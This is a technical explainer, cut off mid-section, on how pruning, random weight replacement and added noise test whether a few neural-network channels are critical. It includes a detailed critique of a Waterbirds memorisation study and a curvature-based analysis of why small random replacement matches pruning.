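# Pruning, random replacement and added noise as tests of whether a few network units are critical

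## The three ways of altering a unit, and what "critical" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing units, connected by numbers that are adjusted during training. Researchers can test which units matter by damaging a trained network and measuring how much worse it performs. Neuroscientists do similar experiments on brains. Morcos and Barrett (2018) explain in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that deleting an important unit should lower performance substantially, while deleting an unimportant one should have little effect. Researchers usually delete a unit by setting it to zero. Some then repeat the experiment with random numbers instead of zeros, and count a similar result as further evidence that the unit is critical.

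*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, an image-classification study by You, Dai and colleagues (2025), found that zeroing channels and giving them random weights changed accuracy by similar amounts. (A channel is one part of an image network, explained below.) The study used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, divided into four groups. One was a minority group, meaning training examples in which some incidental feature goes against the usual pattern for the class. Zeroing the three top-ranked channels changed accuracy on the minority group by 9.66 percentage points, and giving them small random weights changed it by 9.93 points. For the other groups, the changes were 3.34 and 3.39, 0.26 and 0.28, and 5.29 and 5.32 points. All these figures give the size of the change without a plus or minus sign. The researchers made random changes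 of this kind to obtain "more credible supporting evidence on the existence of critical neurons".

What the second measurement adds to the first depends on how each change affects a channel and on what a person claims by calling that channel critical.

### Units, weights and gradients

A network passes its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, f(w·x + b), where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights, b for the bias and f for the function. A common choice of f is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. After training,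 the weights stay the same for every photograph, but the activation varies.

Most image networks also contain convolutional layers. In these layers, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image or an earlier layer's output, and the network computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. One filter and its map make up one output channel. Since the same weights serve every position, experimenters generally alter a channel as a whole. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, use "unit" for a single neuron in an ordinary layer and for a whole map in a convolutional one. This usage is convenient because many authors write "neuron" for both. For example, the "neurons" that You and colleagues altered in ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, are channels.

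Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a classifier, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The gradient of the loss has one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope.

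Researchers also use weight size and gradient size to pick candidate units. You et al. ranked channels by the overall size of their weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and, separately, by the size of the gradient with respect to those weights. Neither ranking settles whether a channel matters, so researchers test that by altering the channel. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas setting a large weight to zero is a large one.

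### Pruning, random replacement and added noise

Let w stand for one trained weight in the unit, and let ε be a number drawn at random from N(0, σ²), the Gaussian or bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise scale σ fixes how large the random numbers tend to be: about two thirds of them fall between −σ and σ. Each weight in the unit gets a draw of its own. The three changes are then:

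- pruning: w becomes 0;
- random replacement: w becomes ε;
- added noise: w becomes w + ε.

A neuron with weights 0.6 and −0.8, no bias, and inputs 2 and 1 has a sum of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Pruning brings the sum to 0. If σ is 0.3 and the two random draws are 0.1 and 0.3, random replacement makes the sum 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which doesn't depend on the trained weights. Added noise changes the weights to 0.7 and −0.5 and the sum to 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, which is the original 0.4 plus the random 0.5. So added noise disturbs the trained signal but keeps it, whereas pruning and random replacement remove it. Pruning has only one possible outcome, but the outcome of a random change varies with each draw, so You and colleagues averaged the results of their random changes over ten random seeds. They used noise scales of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and called random replacement "random initialization". They note that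 it converges to pruning as σ shrinks.

Engineers also use "pruning" to mean removing weights to make a network smaller, then training it further so that it recovers. Experimenters who want to know what a unit was doing skip the further training because recovery would hide the damage.

All three changes can act on a unit's weights or on its activation. Morcos and colleagues performed their deletions "in activation space, rather than weight space", letting the unit compute as usual and then fixing its output at zero, while You and colleagues altered weights. For pruning, the two methods often have the same effect. If a unit's weights and bias are set to zero, its weighted sum is zero for every input, and so is its output after a ReLU. The effects can differ where batch normalisation follows the unit, as it does in ResNet-50. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored average from each channel,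 rescales the result and adds a learned constant, so a channel whose filter is all zeros has a fixed output that need not be zero.

With noise, it matters more whether the change is made to the weights or the activations. A single draw of noise added to a unit's weights alters its response to every image in one consistent way. The standard deviation of that alteration is σ times the length of the input vector, so it grows with the inputs. Noise added to an activation can take a new value for every image and doesn't depend on the size of the inputs. Its effect depends on how much the activation normally varies, so Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each unit's own variance. They also added it to all units at once, so their experiment measured how robust a whole network is and cannot show whether any particular unit is critical.

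### Four claims under one word

In the weakest sense, a unit is critical if it is sensitive, meaning that changing it shifts accuracy. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, define a language model's critical neurons in roughly this sense, but they measure perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) instead of accuracy. They rank neurons by how much their activations change when the input is noisy, then zero them one after another from the top of the list until perplexity has risen tenfold. They call the neurons zeroed by that point critical. Supporting such a claim requires a score before the change, a score after it, and a threshold for a large difference.

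Even this modest claim depends on how the unit is altered. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) replaced a whole layer's trained weights with untrained ones, and called the layer "critical" if performance suffered and "ambient" if it didn't. The untrained weights were either the layer's own values from before training or a fresh random draw. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, fresh random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but restoring the original starting values did serious harm only in the first layer. The result also depends on how the effect is measured. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) also puts random values into layers, but measures how far the network's output probabilities move, which they can do even when no answer changes from right to wrong.

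A unit may contribute to the network's output even if altering it causes only a small shift, because another unit may do the same work and compensate. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason that experiments that delete one unit at a time can mislead.

A stronger claim is that the unit is distinctive, meaning that changing it shifts accuracy more than the same change to comparable units does. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), researchers disabled 5,228 neurons that they had linked to grammar, about 1.1% of the neurons they examined in a language model. The model's predicted next word then changed grammatical category in 41.2% of cases on average. When they disabled an equal number of randomly selected neurons in each layer, the figure was about 3.6%. Without this comparison, a reader could not tell whether removing any 5,228 neurons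 would have had the same effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers who interpret networks too rarely state what result would count against their claims. A claim of distinctiveness would be contradicted if changing the comparison units shifted accuracy just as much.

How closely the comparison units must match the supposedly critical ones is a matter of judgement, but the two groups must at least be equal in number. Taking the comparison units from the same layers controls for one layer being fragile, and matching the size of their weights controls for the chance that altering any units with large weights would have the same effect.

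"Critical" can also mean that a unit matters more for one group or task than for others, an effect that the average over all examples may hide completely. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they set the weight and bias of one unit that responded to beds to zero, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Testing for this kind of importance requires measuring the effect of the alteration separately for each group. Showing that the difference comes from the unit, and not from a general fragility of one group's examples, also requires separate scores for the groups after the same alteration to comparison units. In the bed example, the affected classes give some support to this claim, because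 one would expect a bed detector to help identify youth hostels and bedrooms.

The most demanding claim is that the unit stores particular information, such as the label of a training image that the network has memorised. A fall in accuracy is not enough to establish this, as Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) show in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*. They trained image classifiers on data in which a tenth of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the network could learn those labels only by memorising them. They then reset one layer to its values from before training, froze the other layers, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples alone. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels, although the retrained layer had not been trained on those examples since its reset. The information must have been in the other layers. A layer can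 therefore be sensitive, in that the network fails when the layer's weights do not work, without holding anything the network needs for its memorised labels.

The test is informative only if the wrong labels come back. If they do not, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have settled on a different solution. For one layer of a digit classifier, accuracy on the mislabelled examples passed 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

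Maini and colleagues also trained a network in which they assigned each example in advance to a small set of neurons that were active only when that example came up. Zeroing those neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell only from 99.9% to 90.8%. This result is persuasive because training had tied the neurons to particular examples. In an ordinary network, the same fall would show that accuracy on the mislabelled images depended on the zeroed neurons, but not what those neurons contained.

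### Varying the method and varying the units

An experimenter can vary how units are altered and which units are altered, and combining these choices gives four possible measurements. The table below gives the CelebA figures from You and colleagues alongside results from a language-model study, *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which are accuracies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Ji and colleagues zeroed 90 chosen neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which gives the model about 1.2 million. They also zeroed 90 random neurons. In a further experiment, they replaced each chosen neuron with a randomly selected one from the same layer and the same kind of weight matrix, a change that is random but not Gaussian.

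| | Chosen units | Comparison units |
|---|---|---|
| **Pruning** | You and colleagues: shift of 9.66 points<br>Ji and colleagues: from 71.3% to 0% | You and colleagues: no figure<br>Ji and colleagues: from 71.3% to 70.6% |
| **Random change** | You and colleagues: shift of 9.93 points<br>Ji and colleagues: from 71.3% to 0% | You and colleagues: no figure<br>Ji and colleagues: no figure |

Comparing results down a column, where the method changes but the units stay the same, can show whether a result depends on setting the units to zero in particular. A claim that the units are distinctive requires a comparison across a row, where the same method is applied to different units. You and colleagues follow pruning with random replacement and then with added noise, which moves down the left-hand column each time and leaves the right-hand column empty.

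## The Waterbirds study: three changes to the same few channels

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, You and colleagues set out to explain why image classifiers often fail on new examples of an unusual kind, even when they handled that kind better in training. They proposed that a network spreads what it learns about common examples across most of its channels but memorises rare examples in only a few. If so, damaging those few channels should reduce accuracy on the rare examples but have little effect on the common ones. They tested this mainly on a set of bird pictures called Waterbirds, and also on CelebA.

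### Four groups of birds

Each Waterbirds picture combines a bird from one photograph with a background from another, and the network has to classify the bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training pictures, about 95% of landbirds appear on land and about 95% of waterbirds on water, so a network that used only the background would classify about 95% of them correctly. Researchers call the background a spurious feature because it usually matches the right answer but doesn't determine it. The exceptions, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, form two minority groups.

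| Group | Training images | Accuracy before any change | Images classified correctly | Value of one image, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 97.34% | 3,405 | 0.03 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 47.83% | 88 | 0.54 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 69.64% | 39 | 1.79 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 97.63% | 1,032 | 0.09 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. They matter because the study's results are all percentages, and in the smallest group a shift of 3.57 points is two birds. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) reports the same group sizes.

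You et al. write in their results section that they measured these accuracies on the training set, but in their methods section that all their accuracies come from the test set. The results section is almost certainly right, because all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of training images.

Memorisation, as You and colleagues define it, means that a network predicts atypical training examples accurately but does less well on new examples of the same kind. The accuracies in the table fit this definition poorly for one minority group. The network misclassified 96 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water, which is slightly worse than chance. It can have memorised at most the other 88, and it may have classified some of those correctly by recognising the bird.

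CelebA has a larger minority group. The network must decide whether a person has blond hair, and sex is the spurious feature. The training set has 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men. Each photograph of a blond man accounts for 0.07 percentage points of the group's accuracy, so two or three photographs cannot cause a shift of several points.

### How the researchers chose the channels

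You and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, by reducing the average loss over all the pictures, for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. After each epoch they tested the network on separate validation pictures, and they kept the version with the best accuracy on its worst group.

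They then ranked all the channels in the network by weight size (the weight norm) and, separately, by gradient, and took the top one, two or three from each ranking. The norm ranking doesn't depend on the pictures, so it gives the same channels for all four groups.

The gradient ranking yields a separate list for each group. For group j and channel i, the researchers computed

v(i, j) = ∂L(D_j) / ∂z_i,

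where L(D_j) is the cross-entropy loss on the training images of group j and z_i stands for all the weights in channel i. They chose the channels for which v(i, j) was largest overall, altered them, and measured the accuracy of group j. The shift for waterbirds on land therefore comes from channels picked with waterbirds on land, and the shift for landbirds on land from channels picked with landbirds on land. The lists may overlap, but the paper has no figures on how much. A difference between two groups under the gradient ranking could reflect the groups, the channels or both. Only the norm ranking compares the groups on the same units.

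For each group, the researchers reported

Δ(j) = |accuracy before the change − accuracy after it|.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a rise of five points and a fall of five points look the same. You and colleagues describe the shifts as declines in several places, but readers cannot check this from the figures. The sign is especially important when a network has only two possible answers. If zeroing a channel makes the network more likely to answer "landbird", it will misclassify some waterbirds on land that it used to get right, and correctly classify some landbirds on water that it used to get wrong. Both minority groups will show a shift, even though accuracy improved in one of them.

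### What pruning did

When You and colleagues zeroed the channels with the largest gradients, accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points in a minority group and 2.15 in a majority group. The larger shift came from zeroing two channels and corresponds to 22 pictures of landbirds on water. The smaller shift came from zeroing three channels and corresponds to about 75 pictures if the group was landbirds on land, or about 23 if it was waterbirds on water. In either case, the majority shift, which the researchers call minimal, involved at least as many pictures as the largest minority shift. Percentages are still the right measure of how much a group's accuracy depends on a channel, but the minority result is based on few birds.

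For the norm ranking, You and colleagues published the shifts for up to ten channels. The table adds the approximate number of images in brackets.

| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water (minority) | Waterbirds on land (minority) | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (35) | 4.90 (9) | 3.57 (2) | 0.38 (4) |
| 2 | 0.57 (20) | 3.07 (6) | 7.15 (4) | 0.18 (2) |
| 3 | 0.94 (33) | 1.63 (3) | 10.72 (6) | 0.28 (3) |
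| 5 | 3.70 (129) | 20.72 (38) | 4.55 (3) | 1.26 (13) |
| 10 | 4.06 (142) | 20.01 (37) | 9.07 (5) | 1.42 (15) |

In every row, both minority groups shifted by more points than either majority group. This is evidence that these channels matter proportionally more to the minority groups, and it is better evidence than the larger gradient figures because all four groups lost the same channels.

The table is harder to explain as a record of stored memories. If each channel held part of what the network had memorised about the minority pictures, we would expect the damage to build up as more channels were removed. Among landbirds on water, the shift falls from 4.90 to 3.07 and then 1.63 points before jumping to 20.72. Among waterbirds on land, it climbs to 10.72 points with three channels removed and drops to 4.55 with five. Channels that push the network towards opposite answers could produce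 this pattern, because removing one would partly undo the effect of removing another. The channels also affect the majority groups. Zeroing the top three shifted the tally by about 36 pictures in those groups, compared with about nine in the minority groups.

You et al. repeated the pruning one layer at a time, zeroing the top three channels in each convolutional layer. The minority groups again tended to shift more. The layers where this happened were spread over the early part of the network, not just in the last few layers. The researchers think this agrees with the finding by Maini et al. that memorisation is not confined to particular layers.

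You, Dai and colleagues describe another test, layer rewinding, in an undated set of slides about *The Silent Majority*. They replaced one layer's weights with the weights that layer had 5 to 40 epochs earlier in training. If a group's accuracy changed by one percentage point, they counted the layer as sensitive for that group. More layers were sensitive for the minority groups, but the threshold is much easier to reach in a small group. It takes a changed prediction for only one waterbird on land or two landbirds on water, compared with 11 waterbirds on water or 35 landbirds on land.

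### What the random changes did

You and colleagues next altered the top channels by random replacement and by added noise. The table below compares the Waterbirds results for the top one to three channels. Both random changes use the smallest noise scale, σ = 0.005. The entries for added noise are approximate because they are read off the chart axes in the first preprint, *The Silent Majority* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

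| Change | Shift in minority groups, in points | Shift in majority groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, channels with largest gradients | up to 11.96 | up to 2.15 |
| Pruning, channels with largest norms | 1.63 to 10.72 | 0.18 to 1.00 |
| Random replacement, both rankings | about 2 to 12 | 0 to 2.6 |
| Added noise, channels with largest gradients | at most about 1.5 | smaller |
| Added noise, channels with largest norms | at most about 0.8 | smaller |

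Random replacement and pruning give closely matching results here, as one would expect if weights drawn close to zero act much like zeros in any channel. You and colleagues give the same explanation.

Added noise had a far smaller effect than the other two changes. On Waterbirds, a shift of 1.5 points corresponds to less than one image of a waterbird on land, or about three images of landbirds on water. The shifts grew when the researchers raised σ to 0.02, but only to about 3 points at most in the charts. You and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the trained weights, which remain under the noise. They still count the result as agreeing with pruning because the minority groups shifted more than the majority groups, even though the shifts were smaller.

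With shifts this small, the order of the groups is weak evidence. The researchers averaged their results over ten random seeds, and their formula takes the absolute value of each shift. If they applied the formula to each run before averaging, rises and falls could not cancel out, and small groups would show larger average shifts simply because they contain fewer images. Suppose that a draw of noise gives every image, in every group, a 2% chance of changing the number of correct answers by one, with increases and decreases equally likely and each image independent of the others. The average absolute shift would be about 1.3 percentage points in a group of 56 and about 0.2 in a group of 3,498. This is only an illustration, because real images all pass through the same altered channel and so are not independent. But in this example, noise that affects every image alike produces a difference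 between the groups about as large as the one in the charts.

### Figures that do not fit together

The noise scales for random replacement are in doubt. For the channels with the largest norms, the paper's caption lists σ values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, but the slides by You and colleagues label the results 0.02, 0.1 and 0.15. The preprint's charts give some support to the slides. The axis labels on the three charts for these channels stop at 7, 3 and 10 points. The caption gives σ = 0.005 for the first chart, but the main chart for that noise scale has labels up to 10, and pruning the same channels gave a shift of 10.72 points. A σ of 0.02 or more might explain why the first chart shows a smaller shift than pruning did. The larger values would also mean that random replacement gave different results from pruning, by a wide margin at one noise scale, and that the two match closely only when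 the random weights are small.

Some smaller discrepancies affect what the researchers counted:

- According to the paper, the network trained for 100 epochs before the researchers altered it. According to the slides, it trained for 40.
- You and colleagues report that the channels with the largest gradients tend to have large norms as well, and they use this to explain why both rankings work. Their charts of the overlap cover the top 0.01% of neurons, and the vertical axes run to 300 and 600 neurons. ResNet-50 has roughly 26,500 convolutional channels, and 0.01% of those is two or three. The charts must count something smaller than a channel, or pool many sets of results.
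- Zeroing fixed channels in a single network can have only one outcome, so each shift should be a whole number of images. In the norm table, 3.07 points among landbirds on water is 5.65 birds. An average of ten whole numbers would not give this figure either.

The published record does not settle any of these points. Settling them would require either the original results for each run, including the sign of each shift, or the code, which You and colleagues offer on request.

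### From sensitive channels to memorised birds

The case for critical channels can hold even if some published figures are wrong. Pruning and random replacement both affected the minority groups more than the majority groups, and this pattern changed little with the choice of ranking. Small random weights had nearly the same effect as zeros, so the damage does not require weights of exactly zero.

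This evidence supports the claim that the chosen channels are sensitive, and the norm ranking on Waterbirds also supports the claim that altering them affects some groups more than others. The evidence does not establish that the channels are distinctive, because the paper has no results for comparison units, although the slides include a control table, discussed later. It also does not establish that the channels store anything about particular pictures.

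In the preprint, You and colleagues link the channels to memorisation by measuring the shifts on training pictures, in keeping with their definition of the term. But shifts on training pictures alone cannot show memorisation. A channel that helped the network recognise waterbirds in general should matter about as much for new pictures as for old ones, while one that stored details of particular training pictures should matter mainly for those. Distinguishing them would require the same measurements on test pictures, which the preprint does not include. The norm ranking would suit that comparison better than the gradient ranking, which picks channels by their influence on the loss for the training pictures. Such channels could easily affect those pictures more than others, whether or not they store anything.

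The researchers' other argument comes from an attempt to repair the network. They took a network after 40 epochs of ordinary training and trained it for 20 more alongside a pruned copy of itself. The procedure for each epoch was as follows:

1. Make a fresh copy of the network and zero the top 0.01% of its channels.
2. Make two randomly altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping or rotating it, and give one to the network and the other to the copy.
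3. Adjust the weights so that the network and the copy represent the same picture similarly and different pictures differently, and so that the network still gives the right label.

You et al. reasoned that the network and its pruned copy would disagree most about atypical pictures, so making the two agree should teach the network to handle those pictures without relying on a few channels. Accuracy on the worst test group rose from 64.0% to 80.9% when they pruned the copy by norm, and to about 77% when they pruned it by gradient. On CelebA, it rose from 47.0% to 55.6% with norm pruning and 57.8% with gradient pruning. On a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group rose from 52.7% to as much as 76.5%.

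These large gains support the claim that the training procedure helps the worst group, but they are much weaker evidence about the channels. The researchers varied many parts of the procedure, but they did not try pruning random channels in the copy, or pruning none, so the extra training, the altered pictures or the new loss could be responsible for the gain. The loss certainly contributed, since the gain fell from 16.87 points to 7.32 when the researchers checked the labels with cross-entropy instead of the usual squared error.

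Which channels are pruned seems to matter less than one would expect if a tiny set held the memorised pictures. Pruning 10% of the channels by norm, a thousand times as many, still gave a gain of 9.81 points. Timing also had a large effect. Starting the procedure after 30 epochs cut the gain to 1.87 points, and stopping it after 10 epochs left the worst group 9.04 points below the starting figure of 64.0%. That starting figure comes from test pictures, yet it is well above the 47.83% that the network in the pruning experiments scored on its own training pictures of landbirds on water. The researchers therefore probably repaired a different network from the one where they found the critical channels.

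A better score on the worst group would not prove that the network memorised less. Zhang, Pang and Mauw measured memorisation on Waterbirds by training 32 networks, each on half of the pictures. For each picture, they compared the outputs of networks that had trained on it with those of networks that had not. A large difference means that the network's answer depends on having seen that picture. The minority groups had higher memorisation scores on average, which supports You and colleagues' premise that networks memorise unusual pictures more than ordinary ones.

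Zhang, Pang and Mauw then tried two established remedies for spurious features. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains the network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from each group. Ordinary training gave 34.3% accuracy on the worst test group, which robust optimisation raised to 78.1% and reweighting to 77.7%. Neither reduced memorisation of the minority groups, and robust optimisation increased it. Reweighting leaves every convolutional channel unchanged, so a network can do far better on its worst group with all its supposedly critical channels intact.

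You and colleagues softened their hypothesis between the preprint and the journal. In the abstract of the January 2025 preprint, they hypothesised that unequal performance between groups is a by-product of memorisation "confined to a small set of neurons". They also wrote in the preprint that the three tests together confirm "the existence of a small subset of critical neurons" for memorising minority examples. In the journal, they hypothesise that such memorisation is concentrated in a small subset of neurons and "plays a key role" in the inequality, which leaves room for other causes.

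## Why small random replacement matches pruning for any unit

Random replacement converges to pruning as the noise scale shrinks, as You and colleagues note. This happens for every unit, including those the network hardly uses, so the match between the two is weaker evidence. A short calculation gives the size of the remaining difference and helps identify more informative random changes.

### Predicting damage from slope and curvature

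Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) developed the method in *Optimal Brain Damage* to shrink a network that read handwritten digits. They wanted to delete the weights that mattered least, but testing the deletion of each of the network's 2,578 adjustable numbers would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect of each deletion from the slope and curvature of the error at the trained weights.

The same estimate works for a whole unit. Let w be the list of its d trained weights, and let δ be the list of changes that an experimenter makes to them. The loss then rises by approximately

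g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, a list of d slopes, and H is the Hessian, a d-by-d table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. The diagonal of H holds each weight's own curvature. For a single weight, the formula reduces to the slope times the step, plus half the curvature times the square of the step.

Each way of altering the unit corresponds to a different δ: −w for pruning, ε (the list of random draws) for added noise, and ε − w for random replacement. Substituting ε − w into the formula gives

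−g·w + ½ wᵀHw + (g·ε − wᵀHε) + ½ εᵀHε.

The draws have mean zero, so the part in brackets averages to zero over many draws. The draws for different weights are independent, so only the diagonal of H contributes to the average of the last term. The square of each draw averages σ², so that average is ½σ² tr(H), where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal of H.

| Change | δ | Average rise in loss |
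|---|---|---|
| Pruning | −w | −g·w + ½ wᵀHw |
| Added noise | ε | ½σ² tr(H) |
| Random replacement | ε − w | −g·w + ½ wᵀHw + ½σ² tr(H) |

Within this approximation, then, random replacement raises the loss on average by as much as pruning and added noise combined, so its result can be calculated from the other two. Halving σ cuts the noise term to a quarter. As σ shrinks, the effect of random replacement approaches that of pruning, and the effect of added noise approaches zero, whatever the unit does.

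The noise formula is accurate in practice when the noise is small. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights of several trained networks and averaged the rise in loss over 100 draws. The formula predicted this rise to within 3%. They had to use a different range of σ for each kind of network because the networks' weights differed in scale.

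Le Cun and colleagues dropped the gradient term because they assumed that training ends at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Dropping it is not safe for the Waterbirds groups, because training reduces the average loss over all the pictures. At a minimum, the groups' gradients cancel when weighted by group size, but each group's gradient can still be large. Zeroing a channel may therefore lower the loss for one group and raise it for another. Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization*, also keep the term, because they prune networks that have not yet reached a minimum.

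The gradient's effect averages to zero over many runs with added noise, but in a single run the term g·ε typically changes the loss by about σ times the length of g. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) similarly warns that this term can have large effects in training with weight noise. You and colleagues chose some of their channels for having the largest gradients. If the noise is small enough, these are also the channels where a single draw typically changes the group's loss most, so adding noise to them partly repeats the ranking that selected them.

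### An important unit and a trivial one

Suppose that a unit has 100 weights with a norm of 1, that the gradient is zero, and that the curvature is the same number, h, in every direction. With σ = 0.005:

- pruning raises the loss by ½ × h × 1 = 0.5h;
- added noise raises it by ½ × 0.000025 × 100 × h = 0.00125h on average;
- random replacement raises it by 0.50125h on average.

Random replacement does on average 0.25% more damage than pruning, whatever the value of h. For an important unit with h = 2, pruning raises the loss by 1 and replacement raises it by 1.0025. For a trivial unit with h = 0.0002, the increases are 0.0001 and 0.00010025. The damage from a single random draw has a standard deviation of about 1% of the pruning effect, and averaging ten draws reduces this to about 0.3%.

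The same example explains why added noise has a weak effect. Here it does one four-hundredth of the damage of pruning. This fraction is the square of the ratio of σ to the typical size of a trained weight, which is 0.1 in this unit. Replacement therefore tends to match pruning most closely in channels with large norms. An experimenter who chooses the channels with the largest norms makes agreement more likely before running the test.

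In real networks, the loss curves more in some directions than in others, which can make the match less close at a given σ. Pruning moves the weights along one line, from w to zero, while noise moves them in all directions. If the curvature is 0.1 along that line and 10 in the other 99 directions, pruning raises the loss by 0.05 and replacement at σ = 0.005 raises it by about 0.062, or 25% more. Reducing σ to 0.001 cuts the excess to 1%. The limit still holds, but σ must be smaller for a unit whose removal has little effect but whose abnormal output does harm.

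### How small is a noise scale of 0.005?

A standard deviation of 0.005 is small compared with that of the random weights a network has before training. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) derives a widely used rule for setting those weights, meant to keep signals from growing or fading as they pass through many layers. The rule draws the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each filter. A 3×3 filter that reads 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs, which gives √(2/576), or about 0.059, almost twelve times 0.005. Wider layers start with smaller weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.021 for a 3×3 filter that reads 512 channels.

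The table below applies the equal-curvature example to filters whose weights still have their starting scale. It shows how much more random replacement would raise the loss than pruning would.

| Noise scale σ | 3×3 filter reading 64 channels | 3×3 filter reading 512 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 92% |
| The filter's own starting scale | 100% | 100% |

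Training changes the size of weights, so these percentages are only a guide, but they show that σ = 0.02 is close to full strength in a wide layer and weak in a narrow one. This makes a single σ awkward for a whole network. In the CelebA experiments by You and colleagues, the minority group's shifts under random replacement stayed within 1.2 points of the pruning figures even at σ = 0.02, the largest value they report for that dataset. Either the new weights were still small compared with the trained ones, or the network tolerated the random output well.

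The calculation also provides a check on the Waterbirds results. A supplementary table in You et al. lists signed average accuracy shifts at σ = 0.005, though only for the two random changes. It shows that average accuracy fell for both minority groups every time. For the two channels with the largest gradients, random replacement lowered accuracy on landbirds on water by 11.80 points, close to the 11.96-point shift from pruning.

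The figures for the channels with the largest norms do not match in this way:

| Three channels with the largest norms | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning (sign not given) | 1.63 | 10.72 |
| Labelled as random replacement | −10.03 | −3.54 |
| Labelled as added noise | −1.09 | −9.13 |

If σ really was 0.005, random replacement should have come much closer to pruning than it did. The line for added noise is far too close to pruning, and it conflicts with the preprint's charts, where added noise changed accuracy by less than one point for these channels. The most likely explanation is that someone mislabelled the lines, the noise scales or both.

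### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula uses the slope and curvature at the trained weights, so it becomes less reliable as the change gets larger. Le Cun and colleagues found that predicted and actual error agreed well until they had deleted about 800 of their 2,578 parameters, roughly 30%. Beyond that point the prediction was too low, partly because they had treated each deletion as separate and partly because they had begun to delete larger weights, for which slope and curvature are not enough. The channels that You and colleagues zeroed had the largest weights of all, so the formula could badly misjudge the damage.

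Pruning and random replacement match despite this problem. Replacing weights with random numbers is the same as setting them to zero and then adding noise. In the 100-weight example, pruning moves the weights a distance of 1, but the pruned and replaced weights end up only about 0.05 apart. The loss may behave in complicated ways between the trained weights and zero, but the two results must still converge as long as a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the network's output.

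Random replacement can approach pruning more slowly than the formula implies. A ReLU's output has a sharp corner at zero, and zeroing a simple neuron's weights and bias puts it exactly at that corner. Small random weights then give it an average output of about 0.4 times σ times the length of its input vector. This average is proportional to σ, not σ², so halving σ only halves the difference from pruning.

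Accuracy, unlike loss, changes in steps because each image counts as either right or wrong. Loss can therefore rise considerably without changing accuracy, and a tiny change can flip the answer for an image near the boundary between two answers. On a fixed set of images, if none lies exactly on a boundary, a small enough σ leaves every answer the same as in the pruned network, so random replacement and pruning shift accuracy by exactly the same amount. Likewise, small enough added noise does not change accuracy at all. Both results hold whether or not the unit is important.

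### How batch normalisation affects the match

*Modulating early visual processing by language* (2017) explains that batch normalisation in networks such as ResNet-50 uses averages from the current batch of images during training and stored averages afterwards. Whether small random replacement resembles pruning depends on which averages are used.

With stored averages, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, give the output of a channel as

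y = γ(x − m)/√(v + c) + β,

where x is the filter's weighted sum, m and v are its stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned numbers, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an experimenter zeroes the filter, x becomes zero everywhere and the output becomes the constant β − γm/√(v + c).

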